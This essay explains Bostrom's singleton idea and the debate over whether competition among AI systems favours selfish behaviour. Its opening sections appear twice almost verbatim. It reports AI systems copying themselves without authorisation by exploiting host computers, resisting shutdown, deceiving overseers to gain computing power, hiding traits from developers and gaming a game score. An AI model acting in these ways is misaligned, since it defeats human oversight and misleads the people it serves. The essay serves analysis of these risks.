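# A singleton as a remedy for evolutionary competition among AI systems

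## What is a singleton, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world government, a dominant artificial intelligence (AI), or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began using the term in the early 2000s, partly to answer a worry about evolution. Minds that run on computers can copy themselves, the copies can differ, and some kinds will spread faster than others. The kinds that spread fastest may not be the ones worth having. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that if such competition would by default eliminate what people value, only a singleton could prevent it.

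### When selection operates

In *The units of selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how fast they spread. Where all three hold, the faster-spreading types make up a growing share of the population. This process is called selection.

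The three principles do not depend on genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) restates them as variation, retention and differential fitness, where fitness means how fast a type spreads. Retention requires less than reproduction, because later versions only have to resemble earlier ones, however that resemblance comes about. Hendrycks's example is the web browser. Chrome added features that drew users, while Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft eventually dropped it for a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread without reproduction, because users switched to it and rivals copied it.

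AI systems could meet the conditions similarly. Suppose 990 shops use copies of one AI assistant to answer customers' complaints. A second developer takes the same model and trains it a little further on a narrower set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The new version replies faster, and ten shops try it. The two versions now provide variation, and there is inheritance because the new one keeps most of what the old one had learned. Suppose also that installations of the original grow by 10 per cent a month and those of the variant by 20 per cent, after counting shops that switch between them. Each month the ratio of variant to original rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The variant overtakes the original after 53 months, and after 53 more it has about 99 per cent of the market, even though installations of the original have grown throughout.

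The first half of this story already happens on a large scale. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and traced which ones descend from which. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across five generations. Its eighteen direct children were five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantisations, which are compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, and one had far more offspring than the other. Use is just as lopsided. The blogger bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs* that the most popular models on the site have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

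Models in the same family also resemble one another more than models picked at random do. But Laufer and colleagues found that a model resembles its siblings more than its parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so the finding suggests that developers keep altering models in the same directions. This is clearest in licences. About 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent–child pairs had different licences, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Some of the changes apparently breached the parent's terms.

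I would not rely heavily on this as evidence of selection, because the researchers mostly compared the models' labels (licence, language, task) and not their behaviour.

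## What is a singleton, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world government, a dominant artificial intelligence (AI), or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began using the term in the early 2000s, partly to address a worry about evolution. Minds that run on computers can copy themselves, the copies can differ, and the kinds that spread fastest may not be the ones worth having. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that if such competition would by default eliminate what people value, only a singleton could prevent that.

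### When selection operates

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to survive and reproduce at rates similar to their parents'. When all three hold, the types that spread faster come to make up more of the population, and this process is called selection.

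The three principles don't refer to genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) restates them as variation, retention and differential fitness, where fitness means how fast a type spreads. Retention is a weaker requirement than reproduction because later versions only have to resemble earlier ones, by any means. Hendrycks's example is the web browser. Chrome added features that drew users, while Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible with many sites. Microsoft eventually dropped it for a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread without reproduction, as users switched to it and rivals copied it.

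AI systems could meet the conditions in a similar way. Suppose 990 shops use copies of one AI assistant to answer customers' complaints. A second developer copies the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples. The result replies faster, and ten shops try it. There is now variation, and also inheritance, since the new version keeps most of what the old one had learned. Suppose installations of the original then grow by 10 per cent a month and those of the variant by 20 per cent, after accounting for shops that switch between them. Each month the ratio of variant to original rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The variant overtakes the original after 53 months, and after 53 more it has about 99 per cent of the market, even though installations of the original have kept growing.

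Much of this already happens on a large scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One language model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants across five generations. It had eighteen direct children: five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantisations, which are compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, and one of those two had far more offspring than the other. Use is just as lopsided, with downloads on the site ranging from none to millions per model, as the blogger bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs*.

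Models in the same family also resemble one another more than models picked at random. Laufer and colleagues found that a model resembles its siblings more than it resembles its parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so the finding suggests that developers keep altering models in the same directions. For example, about 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent–child pairs had different licences, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive terms to looser ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. These findings are better evidence for inheritance than for selection, because the researchers mostly compared the labels that developers attach to models (licence, language, task), which reveal little about whether a model's behaviour helps it spread.

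For now, people do the selecting among AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their successors, but humans still decide at first which systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, use a distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans control which systems reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, where they don't. How close AI is to an ecosystem setting is still disputed, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry*, their answer to a critic who thinks they overstate how close it is.

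### Why it could be fast

Human evolution is slow mainly because human reproduction is slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Neither limit applies to software. A copy of an AI system can work as soon as it starts running, and Bostrom estimated that a population of digital minds could double in days or less.

What counts is the number of generations, as Hendrycks stresses, and the calendar matters only through them. If the complaint-answering assistants went through a round of copying every day instead of every month, with the same growth rates, the variant would overtake in under two months. (Growth of 20 per cent a day means doubling in about four days, which is within Bostrom's range.)

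AI systems could also evolve faster by passing on what they have learned and improving their successors by design, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which describes work by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Biological evolution has to wait for useful chance mutations, and what an animal learns dies with it. AI systems could also adapt before any selection takes place. An agent that foresees which traits will lose can drop them straight away, a possibility raised in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002).

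Hardware limits how fast AI populations can grow, because copies need chips and electricity, and nobody can double the supply of those every few days. Selection continues under this limit. A population that can grow much faster than its resources soon uses all that are available, and from then on one lineage's growth leaves less for the others.

### Two powers, many forms

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The agency at the top would have, among others, two powers:

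- It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether the threat came from inside or outside.
- It could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton needs two powers to solve the evolutionary problem. It must be able to protect itself from rivals, which could otherwise push it aside, and to set rules for those beneath it, whose competition could otherwise carry on as before. The United Nations has neither power, since it cannot tax anyone or overrule its strongest members.

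Whether something is a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to interfere with it. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Beyond this, the definition does not specify what kind of agency a singleton must be. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. So would a superintelligent machine, if nothing else could endanger it or thwart its plans. Another candidate is what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, if it came to dominate the world. The 2004 paper adds a stable alliance of leading powers. For stability, Bostrom imagines members who can verifiably and permanently commit themselves, perhaps with technology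 that reads or fixes their motives, so that the alliance can enforce basic laws on all of them. Present-day alliances, which members can leave, fall far short of this.

The two remaining forms have no ruler. One is convergence. All sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and those values, together with everyone who holds them, would make up the "agency". This stretches the word a good deal. People who agree about what matters can still disagree about how to achieve it, and it is not obvious what would stop the first dissenter.

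The other is a self-enforcing moral code, and Bostrom does describe a mechanism for it. The code tells its followers to favour other followers. While they are few, an outsider loses little by ignoring them. As their number grows, outsiders miss out on preferential treatment from more of the world. If followers can also monitor compliance and punish breaches easily enough, then at some point joining benefits even agents who care nothing for the code, and it can spread to everyone. To produce a singleton, the code would also have to demand quite a lot. A universal rule against theft would still leave states free to race to build weapons. Bostrom has in mind a code detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, the general requirement is that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

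A world government in the ordinary sense is one kind of singleton, but a singleton need not be a monolith. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. A machine singleton might guarantee security, enforce a few other background conditions and otherwise stay almost invisible in daily life. It might even deliberately encourage diversity. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the vices of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement, since some would and some might not. This shows only that a singleton could govern with a light touch, and gives no reason to expect that it would.

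These arrangements differ, but all can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all held back but anyone who held back alone would lose out. Bostrom gives four examples: an arms race, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality in which one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest, and evolution in a direction nobody wants. In the last case, a singleton could deliberately change the fitness function, the rule that determines how much each trait helps its bearer to spread.

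### From remedy to forecast

Bostrom proposed the singleton in response to a problem about evolution. His 2002 paper on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, sorts disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. An appendix describes how evolution might cause this, in eleven steps that Bostrom calls a "suggestive narrative" and not a rigorous proof. In step ten, he argues that steering evolution may work only if there is one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, and adds: "We can call such an organization a singleton." The paper's list of disasters also includes a repressive global regime and a takeover by a single upload, both of which would be singletons, so a singleton could be a disaster as well as a remedy.

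*The Future of Human Evolution* gives the full argument. It was published in 2004, but a draft was circulating by May 2001, so it is about as old as the appendix that summarises it. The 2005 note, published in a journal in 2006, presents the concept separately from the evolutionary argument and treats evolution as one of four coordination problems. It also adds the singleton hypothesis, which is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question and thinks it "more likely true than not".

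One reason for that opinion is that people have organised themselves on ever larger scales throughout history, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues it ends in a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might also make a singleton easier to create and maintain, and a breakthrough could put one agency so far ahead that it could stop others from catching up. A catastrophe might also build support for one, as two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, Bostrom mentions that cryptography could make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control.

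The historical trend seems the weakest of these. A world that settled permanently into three or four great blocs would fit the record of growing political units just as well as a world that united completely. And "eventually" sets no deadline, so continued division could never refute the hypothesis. The technological considerations are stronger, but they depend on how large a lead one project could gain and whether rivals could defend themselves.

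### Will one form, and should one?

Whether a singleton is likely and whether one would be desirable are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. Someone who expects a singleton may start to treat it as desirable, and someone who dreads one may be too quick to call it implausible. Bostrom's hypothesis is only a prediction, and he writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". His note discusses their advantages and disadvantages in separate sections from the forecast. The main disadvantage is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

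The evolutionary argument is that a singleton is necessary if the default course of evolution is bad enough. This could be true even if no singleton ever forms, and it doesn't imply that anyone should now try to build one. Bostrom writes that even if a singleton were the only way to avoid catastrophe, which policies to promote today would remain "a separate question", because creating one might raise other risks, such as an oppressive regime that is global and permanent.

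If a singleton will eventually form, as the hypothesis holds, then opposing all singletons can at most delay one, and the important choice is which kind forms and how. If the hypothesis is false, people who want a singleton for its benefits have to show that they can create one without unacceptable harm. Either way, the evolutionary case for wanting one depends on the claim that unchecked competition would destroy what people value. In 2004, Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against assuming that it would.

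## What would unchecked competition among AI systems select for?

Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that evolution will keep producing good things. He calls the optimistic view Panglossian, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold it can point out that evolution started from unconscious life and produced minds, language and science, and that in the past few centuries technology has made billions of people richer. Bostrom's first reason for doubt is that this progress may have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to look back would live on one of the others and would see a record much like ours. His second is that even if the progress was no accident, the conditions behind it may not last. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom doesn't predict that things will go badly, but he describes two ways they could, neither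 of which requires a war or a malfunction.

### Minds that feel nothing, and minds that only work

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, some people upload their minds to computers and make many copies. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect parts from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload that wants to keep up rents an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves lose ground. The process could end in vast colonies of modules that are far cleverer than any human and enormously productive, but in which nobody feels anything.

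Bostrom's concern is that all this wealth would benefit no one. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since a conscious mind on silicon would matter just as much. The scenario could fail if, for example, a mathematics module works well only with the particular language module and executive it developed alongside. The efficient unit might then look much like a human mind. But that design suits the limits of human neurology, which software wouldn't share.

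In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious, but the ones that spread fastest do nothing except work, perhaps on dull tasks such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Play, love, art and friendship helped human ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not help these workers do so. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns readers against projecting their own feelings onto an emulated worker to judge whether it would suffer, and suggests that how people feel while working today is a somewhat better guide. A workforce selected for output might well like its work, but everything else that people do for its own sake would still be gone.

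Neither scenario looks much like the present, and Bostrom says this is because the present is unusual. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him. Hardly anyone does this, because people want sex and like raising children but have no great desire for offspring in the abstract. Humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that their inherited dispositions don't maximise reproduction in current conditions. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, selection would correct this, for instance by favouring people averse to birth control.

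Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries, partly because people want few children and partly because they can't have them quickly. Neither limit applies to software that copies itself. Suppose an economy doubles every year, far faster than any real one, while a population of uploads doubles every week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads but the economy has grown by only about 14 per cent, so average income has fallen to roughly a nine-hundredth of what it was. A guaranteed minimum income would bankrupt whoever paid it. Without limits on copying, income falls until hardly anyone can afford another copy, and at that level an upload that spends anything on leisure makes fewer copies than a rival that doesn't.

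Pleasures that look useless might survive as advertisements, but Bostrom wouldn't count on it. A peacock's tail shows that the bird has resources to spare, and jokes, poems and parties may send a similar signal about people. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. An auditor might also inspect an applicant's mind directly, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. Even displays that survived might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in north-west America, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

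Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Such agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts both as disasters, the second because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Whether the second is a disaster depends on what would otherwise have happened to those resources. Suppose a million contented people keep their solar system while mindless machines take over other galaxies. The people have lost nearly everything they could have had if they would otherwise have settled those galaxies, but they have lost nothing if nobody else would have reached them.

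### From competitive pressure to selfish AI

Bostrom's scenarios are possibilities, and they mostly concern uploaded humans. Hendrycks makes a stronger claim about AI systems, that competition will probably favour selfish ones, and reaches it by steps that begin with ordinary business decisions:

1. Firms and armed forces hand work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster than people. At first someone checks the output. After months without a correction the checks look like waste, and a firm that keeps paying for them falls behind.
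2. Instructions become vaguer, and the agents' powers grow to match. A firm that once described each advertisement in detail now asks for a whole campaign, and gives the agent a bank account and the authority to hire and fire.
3. Users set different limits. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught.
4. The agent with looser limits has every option that the stricter one has, and a few more. It does better whenever those extra options pay, so more firms adopt its design.
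5. Some traits spread although nobody asked for them. Owners are slower to switch off an agent that is awkward to remove, and they keep one that merely seems useful.
6. AI systems take over the design of their successors, and people lose their influence over what comes next.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour and implies no motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs gets to mate with their mother sooner, and the behaviour spreads whether or not the lion understands why.

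Animals also help one another, and Hendrycks considers whether any of the known reasons for this would protect humans. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer; people, for example, rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection, in which animals help relatives who carry the same genes, would favour other AIs, since humans are far more closely related to cows than to any machine. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within them, but a group of only AIs would probably beat one that had to support humans. More intelligent agents might also be more moral, but this would protect humans only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs act on them.

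Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker than the rest of the argument. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and later language models developed abilities that nobody had planned. Developers accepted less transparency in return for performance, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish, and AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

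The fourth step matters most to the argument, and whether it holds depends on the penalties. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a firm $10,000 and that the authorities catch one breach in twenty. If the fine is $100,000, a breach costs $5,000 on average and is still profitable. If the fine is $300,000, the average cost rises to $15,000. The option to break the rule is then worth nothing, and an agent that sometimes misjudges the odds does worse than one that never tries.

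### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. This has made many breeds meek. Lions became selfish under blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Lewontin's conditions cover both blind and deliberate selection, so we can't predict which traits will spread just from knowing that the conditions are met.

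Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, copying is accurate but not perfect, and change comes in small undirected steps. AI development looks different because firms borrow ideas from competitors, so one system can descend from many others. Engineers also replace whole designs at once, and they choose changes they expect to work. Above all, people decide which systems to release and which to drop.

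Competition between firms might still produce something that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, thanks to regulation and, in aviation, to passengers who avoid airlines that crash. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it so poorly. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. In the comparison with aviation, AI's opacity worries me less than the difficulty of noticing its failures. An AI system that quietly misleads its owner may look like a success, while everyone can see a plane crash.

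Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copied. An AI that understood the selection process might also hide traits that its developers wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection can't explain where the selfishness came from, and that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without anyone responding. This is a good defence of their claim about natural selection, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, because, as they acknowledge, a disaster with some other cause would be just as bad.

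They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves and compete for computing power and money. Such systems would be like an animal population that goes feral when humans lose control of its reproduction. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They add that this behaviour is not yet a consequence of evolution.

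These escaped copies lack variation that they can pass on. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) describes many AI models as single entities that cannot generate variation. The families of models on Hugging Face do vary, but only because developers keep altering them. A thousand identical copies on stolen servers would be a serious security problem, but selection could not favor any of them over the others until some of them changed. That could happen once AI systems design their own successors. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing new ones.

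Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, expect current trends to soon produce systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. There is no agreed way to recognise such a system. Rana and Singh point out that regulators have no measurable threshold for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls, and they propose a formal risk assessment that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

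### What a formal model adds

Human breeding of AIs can favour different traits than market competition does, and a verbal argument can't settle which pressure is stronger. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model to support the verbal argument of Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least early on, keep and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can pay AIs by results, as employers do with staff whose effort they can't observe. If AIs are risk-neutral, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If AIs are risk-averse, they will shirk somewhat, and people may stop investing in the ones that do.

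The natural starting point is the Price equation, which splits the change in the average value of any trait z, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here f is a type's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness of the population, and z′ is the average value of the trait among a type's offspring. The second average gives more weight to types with more offspring. The first part measures selection, which makes a trait more common if its bearers spread faster than average. The second part measures changes between parent and offspring, which come from mutation in animals and largely from designers' modifications in AI.

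Suppose half of a population of AI agents bend rules, and their number grows by 20 per cent a month while the number of other agents grows by 10. Selection alone raises the rule-benders' share from 50 to 52.2 per cent in the first month, and eventually to nearly 100. If developers also find 5 per cent of the rule-benders each month and retrain them to follow the rules, the share instead falls to 49.6 per cent in the first month and eventually settles at 40. If they retrain 9 per cent a month, rule-bending dies out. Retraining a small share of rule-benders each month can therefore offset a large growth advantage, provided that developers can tell which agents bend the rules.

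In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London assumes that people control the computing power while programs design their successors, which is close to Cowen's first assumption. Because a successor can differ from its parent in almost every respect, Harris replaces small random mutations with an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice.

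In this model, fitness need not rise and can even fall to zero. Long-run success depends on the growth of a program's whole line of descendants, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent". Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line leads by 3 to 2, but after two it trails by 3 to 4, and it never recovers. Selection therefore favours programs that design good successors over programs that merely perform well themselves. Fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, one that goes on reproducing unchanged.

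If deceiving the people who allocate computing power adds to an AI's fitness, beyond what its real usefulness earns, then selection increases both usefulness and deception. An honest system worth 8 points loses to one that is worth 6 but appears to be worth 9. This result about deception bears most directly on Hendrycks's argument. Cowen may well be right that AIs will evolve to please their users, but users can only reward what they see. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that developers who breed complex systems judge them by their behaviour in tests, which can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure.

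Harris suggests allotting computing power by performance on a well-defined task, without human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but a score can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Hendrycks describes an AI in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and outscored boats that followed the course. The model also leaves out Cowen's contracts, and its AIs neither communicate nor react to one another, so it cannot show whether they would learn to cooperate.

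### Cooperation, and with whom

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition creates cooperation, and that pessimists overlook where human values came from. Humans evolved friendship, curiosity and a sense of justice under harsh competition for scarce resources, so on his account such competition does not always destroy values.

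Millidge's first piece of evidence is that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Each successful species also creates openings for others, including species that specialise in exploiting it, so its advantage shrinks as it becomes common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

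AI may not work that way. *The sterile society*, a paper from August 2026, describes recommendation systems and language models as narrowing variety, because the popular outputs of one round become the inputs to the next. Being common attracts enemies among plankton, but it brings more exposure on a platform that promotes whatever is already popular. The models on Hugging Face look more like the platform case, since developers there keep making similar changes to a shared parent model.

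The argument about cooperation is stronger because it includes a mechanism. Suppose two traders earn 3 each per round if both deal honestly and 1 each if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, but the partner never trusts the cheat again, so both earn 1 in each later round. Cheating earns more in a single deal. Over two rounds, honesty and cheating from the start both earn 6. Over three rounds, honesty wins by 9 to 7, and its lead keeps growing as long as neither trader knows which round will be the last. Millidge thinks many values are shortcuts that spare people this calculation. Following "Thou shalt not steal" is easier than forecasting who will retaliate, and anger and envy motivate people to punish those who break the rules.

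The mechanism requires the parties to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also deal with one another repeatedly, remember what happened and be able to communicate, and trade must leave both sides better off. AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than humans do, since they could have longer memories and could inspect one another's code. But Millidge also says the process could fail if one AI became far more powerful than the others, or if AIs could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them and so had no use for a general rule against it.

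People who commented on the talk mostly accepted that AIs might cooperate, but asked who would be included. One compared AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but said a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendliness useful, and expected an agent that was friendly only for its usefulness to turn on its allies as soon as they stopped being useful. Someone defending the talk replied, conceding that competition only sometimes produces goodness and that the resulting cooperation might not include humans.

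In the trading example, if one trader loses the ability to refuse further business, the other can collect 5 in every round. Humans who could neither retaliate against AIs nor offer them anything would be in the weaker trader's position. Hendrycks and Millidge disagree less than they first seem to, since both expect AIs to cooperate with one another, and Hendrycks's ravens are an example of what happens to those with nothing to trade.

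Humans might avoid this if they and AI systems came to depend on each other completely. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, whose work features in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, argue that people and AI systems might eventually evolve as one unit, much as two microbes once merged to form the ancestor of all complex cells. Partners who can only reproduce together have little to gain from harming each other. But the precedent is not entirely reassuring, because one of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it.

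### How bad would a fully competitive world be?

Once machines can do every job more cheaply, humans will almost certainly lose the competition for work. Human values might still survive if people can direct AI labour towards things they care about, just as a garden owner too frail to dig can pay a gardener. This works only if agents with good values can compete as effectively as agents without them, which is called the strategy-stealing assumption. If that assumption fails, the agents that come to control the future could be those with power-maximising values, which treat growth and resources as ends in themselves.

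The inhabitants of such a world would have to build spacecraft, defend themselves and solve the problems that clever rivals kept creating. Unlike a mould spreading across the universe, most would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If Millidge is right about plankton, they would also be diverse.

Nobody knows what consciousness requires, so it is unclear whether anyone in a world shaped by this competition would be conscious. Consciousness may come with any mind that keeps track of itself and its surroundings. In that case, competition could not easily remove it without also removing abilities that agents need, and the Mindless Outsourcers would be a less likely outcome than All-Work-And-No-Fun. If consciousness depends instead on some particular feature of human brains, a more efficient design might well leave it out.

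The case for other good things is weaker. Agents in this world would still want things, and getting them might bring pleasure. Some efficient designs are beautiful, but many, such as warehouses, are not. Cooperation would survive among those strong enough to be worth cooperating with, but kindness to the weak probably would not. A more general reason for pessimism is that when two traits are only loosely correlated, strong selection for one tends to weaken the correlation. For example, sweetness was a fair guide to nourishing food until manufacturers began to compete on it.

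If consciousness is hard to remove and the most competitive lives are miserable, a fully competitive world could be worse than an empty one, and its inhabitants would still fight wars. It might instead be about as good or bad as wild nature, which people already disagree about. This uncertainty matters for Bostrom's argument because a singleton has its own dangers. People might reasonably accept a good deal of that danger to avoid a universe of suffering or one with nobody in it. They would have much less reason to accept it if the alternative were a harsh world that still contained a lot worth having.

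## How could a singleton change which AI systems spread?

Suppose there are two types of agent. Type A is eudaemonic and spends part of its income on things it enjoys, so its resources grow by 6 per cent a year. Type B reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent. A starts with 90 per cent of all resources. Each year the ratio of A's resources to B's is multiplied by 1.06/1.10, so B draws level after 59 years, and after 100 years A has about 18 per cent. A's share falls because B grows faster, even though nobody has taken anything from A and it owns 339 times as much as it did at the start.

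If this is the default future, Bostrom thinks it could be changed only by preventing types like B from arising or by modifying the fitness function so that A's way of life spreads. He rejects the idea that B deserves the resources because it is fitter, since a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter than mammals, and that would not be a good outcome.

### Preventing harmful variants

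Computers can copy information almost perfectly. For example, a machine can store each bit three times and use the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Bostrom suggests adding encryption, so that almost any random change destroys a replicator instead of altering it. He would also have each uploaded mind checked repeatedly against the original before anyone runs the copy. If an AI system's goals drifted anyway, Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that people might reset it to an earlier state.

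These methods deal with copying errors, but new traits also arise in other ways. Modules that are harmless separately may behave unexpectedly when combined. A mind that matures, gains a new ability or comes across a new idea may change its priorities. Some AI systems already change like this. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a setup in which an AI agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Two such agents could start out identical and soon become quite different, and no check on the copying would detect the change.

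Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a partial protection. Before an agent modifies itself, it gives others the power to undo the change if they judge that its earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as the judge. But pacts only help agents that want to keep their values. Preventing every harmful variant might require a society to ban enhancement, personal experiments and any social reorganisation. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in its own right.

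Even perfect prevention would come too late, because the starting population already contains fitness-maximisers. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, if they could. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear, and reducing their number only delays the problem. In the two-type example, B catches up after 59 years if it starts with a tenth of all resources, after 124 years if it starts with a hundredth, and after 373 years if it starts with a millionth. If the growth rates were daily instead of yearly, as they might be for software, the longest delay would be about a year.

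Bostrom gives prevention a supporting role, for cases where the harm is clear and specific and prevention is ethically acceptable and takes few resources. His example is a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go much further, recommending central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which must be "absolute and complete". The people in control would then choose which systems reproduce, but they would still have to decide which traits to select for.

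### Changing the fitness function

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes all affect which traits spread. Skill at drafting contracts, for example, is much more useful where courts enforce them. Bostrom doesn't think that favouring eudaemonic agents would amount to propping up the weak, since every society's rules already help to determine who is strong.

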